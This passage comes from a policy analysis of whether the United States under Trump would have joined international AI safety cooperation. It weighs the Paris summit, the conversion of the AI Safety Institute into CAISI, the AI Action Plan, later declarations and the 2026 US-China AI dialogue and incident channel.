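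But the cancellations went beyond the institute, so the White House may simply have wanted a small delegation under its own control. The French programme also gave technical staff little to do, because neither thresholds nor company safety frameworks were on the official agenda. Whoever chose the US delegation could have cut the testers for that reason alone. In that case, their absence was partly an effect of the French agenda, and it would be circular to use it as evidence that the agenda did not matter.

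If the meeting had been about thresholds, leaving its experts at home would have been close to a boycott by the United States, which chaired the network of institutes. The White House might have accepted that. Reuters' sources gave no reason for the cancellations, so the episode shows little more than that joint testing was a low priority in February 2025.

### From safety institute to CAISI

The administration's later decisions help somewhat to explain its earlier ones, though they cannot show what officials thought in February. If Washington had already decided against all work on catastrophic risk, the safety institute should have been easy to close.

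On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The tasks he listed for CAISI were less of a break with the past. It would make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

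Observers disagreed about how much had changed. A statement in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the reform a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to speed and competition.

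Both have a point, because CAISI's role changed more abroad than at home. At home, it kept the core of what Biden's institute had done: agreements with companies and tests for dangerous capabilities. Abroad, Biden's institute had been assigned to work with its counterparts in other countries. Lutnick's department listed only one international role for CAISI, which was to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help secure American dominance of AI standards. The department didn't mention joint tests with other countries' institutes, though it didn't forbid them.

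The word "demonstrable" also narrowed the subject. The Commerce Department's examples do not include loss of control. A text on weapons and cyber attacks would have matched CAISI's new mission, but giving equal weight to loss of control would have gone beyond it.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published the advisers' plan in July 2025 as *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio signed its introduction, Rubio as Trump's assistant for national security. They quoted Vance's Paris speech on the dangers of restricting AI and said the country was in a race it had to win, like the space race.

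Their plan nevertheless contains much that participants at Bletchley Park would have recognised. The administration wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and named cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It wanted CAISI to work with developers to test frontier models for these dangers. It gave a competitive reason as well as a protective one, arguing that because American models were the most advanced, their dangers previewed what foreign adversaries would soon possess.

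The administration also conceded in the plan that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. To address this, it proposed a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack. People worried about loss of control have long asked for this research, but the administration justified it by arguing that the armed forces could not rely on systems whose behaviour they could not predict.

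| Subject | Under Biden | By the end of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the government on the most powerful models | Compulsory | Trump had revoked the requirement |
| Testing agreements with companies | Voluntary | Still voluntary, now through CAISI |
| Tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Joint work with foreign institutes | A stated task of the safety institute | Absent from the Commerce Department's list of CAISI's tasks |
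| International bodies | Signed broad declarations | Criticised many of their efforts, but planned to stay and argue for American positions |
| Misinformation, diversity and climate change in federal guidance on AI risk | Included | The White House recommended removing them |

The plan was hostile to international governance bodies but did not call for a general withdrawal from them. Besides its complaint about cultural agendas, the administration accused the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and others of too often favouring burdensome rules or coming under the influence of Chinese companies. It instructed the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in such bodies to promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence. The warning against "sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies" comes from a passage on export controls, not AI treaties. The White House wanted allies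 to adopt American restrictions on chips and was ready to use tariffs against those that did not.

The plan offers joint work most clearly on biosecurity. It describes screening to catch people who might use AI to make dangerous pathogens, and calls it "essential to work with allies and partners" so that other countries adopt the same measures. The White House's *AI Action Plan*, a web page summarising the document, lists biosecurity and the testing of frontier models under international policy. However, the plan names only American agencies, developers and research institutions as partners for the testing.

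The rhetoric did not soften as the year went on. In December 2025, Trump used the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to describe Biden's order as an attempt "to paralyze this industry". Hostility to regulation thus continued alongside testing for weapons risks for the rest of the year. That hostility does not show that Washington had abandoned the testing, but the strongest form of the symptom argument relies on the same inference.

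### Did competition move everyone at once?

Some observers thought the French agenda and the American refusal both arose because governments everywhere had come to see AI as an economic contest, which made safety a lower priority in Paris, London and Washington. If so, the French agenda did not cause the American exit, and a different agenda would not have changed Washington's decision.

DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), by Mark Scott, describes such a change over the 18 months after Bletchley Park. Scott points out that the EU was changing its position as well as the United States. Macron told the Paris audience that Europe would "simplify" its rules because "we have to resynchronize with the rest of the world." The French organisers hoped the summit would bring investment and make Europe a credible contender in an industry shaped by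 US-China rivalry, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025).

In the Stanford discussion, Rob Reich, a senior fellow at the university's AI institute, named three forces behind the change: French ambition, the open-source AI movement, and DeepSeek. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, shook world markets in January 2025 with a model that could compete with the best American ones at reasoning and cost much less to use. The Cyprus Mail reported that France took this as evidence that the race was still wide open.

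Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order more than a year before DeepSeek's model appeared, and France had chosen the summit's name and main themes by the summer of 2024, so the model probably made both governments more confident in choices they had already made. Rivalry with China and the search for investment predated the model and could have influenced the original decisions, but Biden's officials had faced the same rivalry when they endorsed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China.

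Competition also does not explain why the United States declined to sign the Paris statement. France, Germany, India and China were under similar pressure and wanted their own share of the AI industry, yet they all signed. The difference must come from something particular to Washington, such as the Trump administration's dislike of multilateral bodies and of the words "inclusive" and "sustainable".

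Britain fits the common-cause account better, though not perfectly. Reich saw Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as part of the same retreat from safety, and the Americans dropped "safety" from their own institute's name almost four months later. But Britain's change from "safety" to "security" may reflect a narrower interest in AI risk more than a weaker one. The new name would also have been more welcome in Washington, and these accounts don't show which consideration came first.

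Competition does not necessarily work against safety either. Reich argued that DeepSeek's success disproved the claim, which Vance had repeated in Paris, that calls for safety merely protect large incumbents. A cheap rival model is also a reason to worry about dangerous capabilities spreading, and under the Action Plan, CAISI is to examine Chinese systems for hidden backdoors. Competition explains the optimistic mood in Paris well, but it is a much weaker guide to whether the United States would have worked with allies on a specific threat.

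### Which kinds of cooperation were closed

No summit agenda could have persuaded the United States to accept limits on AI development. Trump had campaigned against much milder rules, and his officials described even reporting and testing requirements as government control. The only international limits that appealed to them were export controls, which restrict rivals. The symptom argument is therefore right about limits on development.

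Agreement on shared risk thresholds was nearly as unlikely if they imposed duties on companies. It is harder to judge whether the administration would have accepted a list of dangerous capabilities without such duties. By June it was testing for several of the dangers that the Seoul ministers had described, so it had a practical use for such a list. In February, though, it had no policy to base one on, and it had not sent the staff best able to discuss one to Paris.

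Nothing in the documents ruled out a US signature on a text about catastrophic risk, but the timing and the forum made one unlikely. Washington would have distrusted a large summit that included China, as it distrusted the World Health Organization, even if the subject had been better. A few allies asking for a short statement on biological and cyber attacks would have had a better chance, particularly after July, though insisting on including loss of control would have reduced it.

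Joint technical work remained the most open option. The administration kept the institute, its voluntary agreements with companies and its tests for weapons risks, so American experts still had something to share, but they needed permission from the White House. It had not refused permission in any of these documents, but it had shown little interest in giving it.

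## What do the agreements Washington has signed and refused since then show?

Since the Paris summit, the Trump administration has had to decide whether to join several other international AI efforts. These decisions make a better comparison than the first three summits because the American president stays the same while the subject, forum and other participants vary. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, describes the meetings of June and July 2026 that appear in the table.

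| Venue and date | Framing | Catastrophic risk | UN role | China present | US action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council, September 2025 | AI and international security | One theme among several | Host | Yes | Rejected global governance of AI |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Scientific assessment of risks | Central | Adviser | Yes | Did not back it |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Access, growth and social benefits | Absent | Not central | Yes | Signed the declaration |
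| G7 summit, Évian, June 2026 | Child safety, supply chains, infrastructure, incident sharing | Not a main theme | None | No | Joined the leaders' declarations |
| Pax Silica summit, Washington, June 2026 | Growth and secure supply chains | Not a main theme | None | No | Led the initiative and signed |
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | Development, safety and human oversight | Within one of four themes | Host | Yes | Sent a working-level official |
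| Summit with Xi Jinping, Washington, September 2026 | Risks, benefits and incidents | "Risks" only | None | Only partner | Agreed to a dialogue and a warning channel |
| Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Economic cooperation, including on AI | Human control, in Xi's remarks | None | Host | Opposed global rules |

Washington signed the New Delhi text alongside China and made its most direct agreement on AI risk with China alone. This counts against the idea, suggested by its treatment of the World Health Organization, that it would avoid any text China had helped to write. The administration was, however, consistently unenthusiastic about the UN.

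### The UN and the scientists' report

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. But the day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI system to verify compliance, and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive part.

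Trump was proposing to use AI against weapons makers, not to control the risks of AI itself. But his administration rejected global AI governance and proposed joint work on a catastrophic danger in the same week, which suggests that it objected mainly to who would be in charge.

The following February, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the members of the UN's new scientific panel on AI. Washington still sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, which was open to all 193 member states. Tanner and colleagues report that she spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. This matches the approach in the July 2025 AI Action Plan, which was to stay in such bodies and argue for American positions.

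The cover argument is harder to reconcile with the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, told Time that the United States had declined to back it after backing the first one. American officials had commented on earlier drafts. The scientists asked for no limits on companies and did not promote diversity or sustainability. They wrote about the dangers that, according to the cover argument, a government would find awkward to dismiss, and other governments, including Britain and China, backed the report. Washington gave no public reason for declining.

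Of these cases, this is the closest to a refusal of a safety text, though the scientists also covered wider social harms and the report did not commit governments to any joint project. Officials may have disliked the word "safety", the international process or particular findings. Still, the United States did not join, even though the document dealt with severe risks and left out most of the language it had reportedly disliked in Paris.

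### What the New Delhi signature shows

The United States, Britain and China were among the 88 countries and organisations that had endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration by 21 February 2026. Its seven themes included skills, science, growth, access to AI resources, and secure and trusted AI. The signatories supported voluntary cooperation that respects national sovereignty. On security, they mostly planned to share tools and good practice, and they did not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

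Kratsios made his remark about totally rejecting global governance at this summit, where he objected to bureaucracies and centralised control and welcomed the change of theme from safety to impact. His speech does not really contradict the American signature, since the declaration gave no international body control over anyone.

Washington's signature in New Delhi supports the view that wording was the obstacle in Paris. Both texts were voluntary and covered wider access to AI and its energy use. But the Paris signatories also supported a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel, and put "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the title. If Washington had been unwilling to sign any joint text on AI with dozens of other countries, it would have refused in New Delhi too.

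The other explanation is that governments readily sign texts that impose no duties. That is true of most governments, but it cannot fully explain the American decisions, because Washington refused the Paris statement, which imposed none. The two explanations together fit the decisions better, since Washington signed only texts that left out the language it disliked and also asked for very little.

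Even this conclusion depends on other conditions having stayed the same, and some had changed. By February 2026 the administration had an AI policy and more experience of such negotiations. It also wanted India, the host, to join Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative. India joined during the summit, and Washington had little reason to spoil the occasion by refusing a harmless declaration.

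The American signature in New Delhi therefore suggests that France could have won one with a blander statement, perhaps by dropping the UN passages and changing the title. It tells us little about whether a safety-focused summit would have worked, because the text the administration signed left out catastrophic risk. The Paris statement left it out too, which is why some safety advocates were glad the administration had refused to sign.

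### Growth abroad, security at home

Washington was most enthusiastic about partnerships it had designed. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of computer chips, AI infrastructure and rare earths. At its second summit, on 25 and 26 June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. Ten partners, including Germany and the EU, joined Pax Silica itself, bringing the number of signatories to its non-binding declaration to 24, according to Tanner and colleagues.

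This was close to what Vance had offered in Paris, which was cooperation on American terms with little regulation. European governments that had signed the Paris statement signed on to those terms, which makes it less likely that the United States had lastingly isolated itself by refusing to sign in Paris.

The G7 summit in Évian, ten days earlier, produced a more mixed result. France was again the host and again invited technology executives, this time to a working lunch with the leaders. One of the nine declarations the leaders adopted called for a safer digital space for minors, and covered age-appropriate AI systems and coordinated action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The leaders also discussed sharing information about AI incidents. But their texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's scheme for AI developers to report on how they manage risks, although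 it had been updated the month before.

So Washington would join a safety promise if the harm was concrete and the group was small. But protecting children is popular in every member country, and is politically much easier for a government than admitting that a leading American product might help someone make a weapon.

At home, meanwhile, the administration was becoming more interested in the most capable models. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security, which set up a classified process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the federal government access to these models for up to 30 days before release. Trump expressly ruled out compulsory licences or permits. The order also created a clearinghouse at the Treasury for finding and fixing software weaknesses.

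Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing, and that the only purpose it gives for the 30 days is to identify which models are covered. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency are in charge, while NIST, which houses CAISI, only advises. In May, CAISI had reached its own agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their unreleased models. It is not clear how the two arrangements fit together.

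The order shows that the same White House could oppose regulation and still worry about dangerous models. It also shows how far American practice had moved by mid-2026 from Vance's complaint about "hand-wringing". That shift does not necessarily make foreign cooperation easier, because security agencies running a classified process can share less with other countries than a measurement agency can. Trump's memorandum on AI and national security, signed three days after the order, dealt largely with the government's own use of AI. It directed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products.

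### The agreement with China

The clearest American step towards AI risk cooperation came in a negotiation with China. During Trump's visit to Beijing in 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Biden administration had held AI talks with Beijing in Geneva in May 2024.

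That summer, former American officials argued that talks with China on AI safety would give Washington useful insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). On this reasoning, a government can want to talk about safety because it distrusts the other side. This argument had a much better chance with the Trump administration than an appeal to shared values.

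#### What the two governments agreed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met for trade talks in New York on 20 September 2026, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first AI dialogue during these talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first under their trade mechanism, but the two governments had held AI talks before. The negotiators proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

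The White House announced the result late on 25 September, and Beijing confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both statements. The two countries had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and claimed that both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's English-language statement used "artificial intelligence". The White House also promised the next exchange "by" November, while Beijing promised it "in" November.

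The agreement was modest, since neither side promised to restrict a model and the published text does not describe any particular danger. Shortly before the White House released its statement, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had finished their summit without a formal AI agreement. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

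Others thought the form of the talks mattered more than their content. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the US-China summit brought no major breakthroughs. But Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the AP that working-level contacts and crisis channels could make the relationship more durable than the leaders' personal diplomacy alone.

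#### The threshold problem returns

A warning channel cannot work until both sides know when to use it. A Chinese commentary account linked to the state broadcaster set out what the November talks would have to settle, in 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in their November AI dialogue"). Its writer had spoken to people on the Chinese negotiating side, who said that time had been too short in September and that specific issues would have to wait. The two governments would need to

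- agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control,
- decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report, and
- give China a full part in discussions of AI, and let more countries be heard.

The first of these is very close to the work on risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had planned to bring to the French summit. More than two years after Seoul, the United States faced the same problem of definition with China, which had not signed the Seoul texts. An agreed list from Paris might have given the negotiators a starting point. But China could have rejected a list it had not helped write, so the value of the lost work is uncertain.

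Bessent's plans were similar. At a gala in New York on 10 November, he said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He also wanted a channel through which either side could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

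His mention of human oversight is significant because the Commerce Department had left loss of control off its list of examples for CAISI in June 2025. By November 2026, a member of Trump's cabinet was proposing to discuss a closely related issue with China.

#### Shenzhen and after

It is unclear whether the November session took place or what it produced. In a Caixin opinion article on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next"), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described it as set for that month. Abiri welcomed the incident channel but pointed out that it would help only after something had gone wrong. He thought the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

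Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that might stifle AI, but conceded that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. China's foreign ministry said he had called for cooperation on "super intelligence" but did not describe any new safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

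The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had gone further and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be allowed to act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xinhua mentions only Xi's general remark about human control, so only the American account supports the claim of an agreement. If Bessent was right, the agreement would extend a narrower understanding from November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

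The two governments were also still competing. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Analysts thought the chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington would test the relationship, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

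Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the tariff truce will probably come up. The AI dialogue began inside the trade talks, so a quarrel about tariffs could end it. That link may also explain why the dialogue started, since Trump wanted a stable relationship with Xi in 2026 and an AI channel was easy for both sides to add.

### Would a narrow security focus have won American support?

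After the Paris summit, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh advised governments to handle the security risks of the most advanced models separately from the rest of the AI agenda, which he thought would make American support easier to win. The agreement with China fits this advice well. It concerned risks and incidents, had nothing about inclusion or the environment, and bypassed the UN and the summit series. Trump accepted it while publicly opposing AI regulation, a contrast Roytburg (2026) drew in the headline of *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Trump's biological weapons proposal and the order on access to frontier models also suggest that the administration took security dangers more seriously than "AI safety".

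An earlier agreement with Britain also shows that the Trump administration was willing to put technical cooperation with an ally in writing. In September 2025, seven months after the Paris summit, the two governments signed a memorandum called the Technology Prosperity Deal, which provided for CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute to work together on measuring the capabilities of advanced models. The administration reportedly paused the deal in December because of a trade dispute, so the commitment was fragile.

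However, these agreements each had a limited subject and only two parties. Washington may have accepted them because of the subject, as Ó hÉigeartaigh would expect, or because it prefers bargaining with one government at a time. Testing which explanation is right would require a short security text open to many countries, and nobody offered the administration one in the cases above.

The International AI Safety Report comes closest to a text limited to severe risk, and Washington did not back it. That is evidence against the simplest version of the advice, that dropping every other topic would be enough. But the scientists' report covered more than security and offered the administration nothing practical in return. A general declaration of concern lacks the benefits of working with China, which could offer information about its own models and incidents, or with Britain, which has one of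 the strongest government testing teams.

The administration also signed its largest joint texts, in New Delhi and at the Pax Silica summit, though they did not focus on catastrophic risk. The United States therefore did not need a security agenda to sign. Such an agenda may have helped get it to do some work, which matters more for AI risk cooperation than a signature.

These cases somewhat change the assessment of the four alternative summits. The amended Paris statement looks less likely to have kept the United States in, since it would have retained the UN passages and the title. A thresholds meeting of about 30 governments looks slightly less likely to have done so. The cases are most encouraging for a small security meeting, particularly if it had offered Washington test results or warnings in exchange for American ones.

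### Nineteen months of change

Officials in September 2026 were responding to much more powerful AI systems than existed in February 2025, so their cooperation does not show that the same cooperation was available earlier. Tanner and colleagues report an estimate by the UN's scientific panel that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. If that rate held for the 19 months between the Paris summit and the agreement with China, the tasks agents could handle became about 7 to 27 times longer.

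Politics had changed as well. According to ChinaTechNews, the September announcement followed weeks of growing calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter AI regulation. By then the administration had a strategy, agreements with the leading companies and a process for identifying dangerous models. When Vance went to Paris, it had only the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that it had inherited from Biden. A warning channel for AI incidents is also easier to justify after incidents have occurred.

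The later agreement is only weak evidence that Washington would have accepted a narrow security arrangement in February 2025, as an example using Fairfield and Charman's formula illustrates. Suppose the chance that it would have accepted was initially put at 25%, and that the probability of the 2026 agreement was 0.6 if it would have accepted and 0.4 if it would not, since new models and incidents could have changed officials' minds in the meantime. The ratio of those two probabilities is 1.5, which raises the chance from 25% to about 33%. These numbers are illustrative, but the ratio would be far from 1 only if little else had changed between the two dates.

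The memorandum with Britain deserves more weight because it came seven months after the summit rather than nineteen, and before most of those changes. But it still came after the Action Plan, when the administration knew what it wanted from CAISI.

At least for large public texts, Washington's refusals are better evidence than its agreements of what it would have signed in early 2025. In February 2026, when it had more evidence of danger and a policy of its own, it still would not back a scientific report on AI risk. It probably would have been no more willing a year earlier.

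### The Geneva summit

Switzerland is due to host the next summit in the series in Geneva in June 2027, while Trump is still president. The UN will hold the second session of its Global Dialogue in New York the month before, so American officials will probably arrive in Geneva with new objections to global governance.

If the Swiss repeat New Delhi's formula in Geneva, an American signature will add almost no information. Washington's response to a short text on biological and cyber attacks, without a UN role and separate from the main declaration, would be far more informative. If Washington signed it, the wording and the forum were probably bigger obstacles in Paris than the subject of catastrophic risk. A refusal would support the symptom argument, particularly if the text's only request were shared testing. The choice of delegation will matter too, since the White House left its testing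 experts at home in 2025 and could send CAISI's staff this time.
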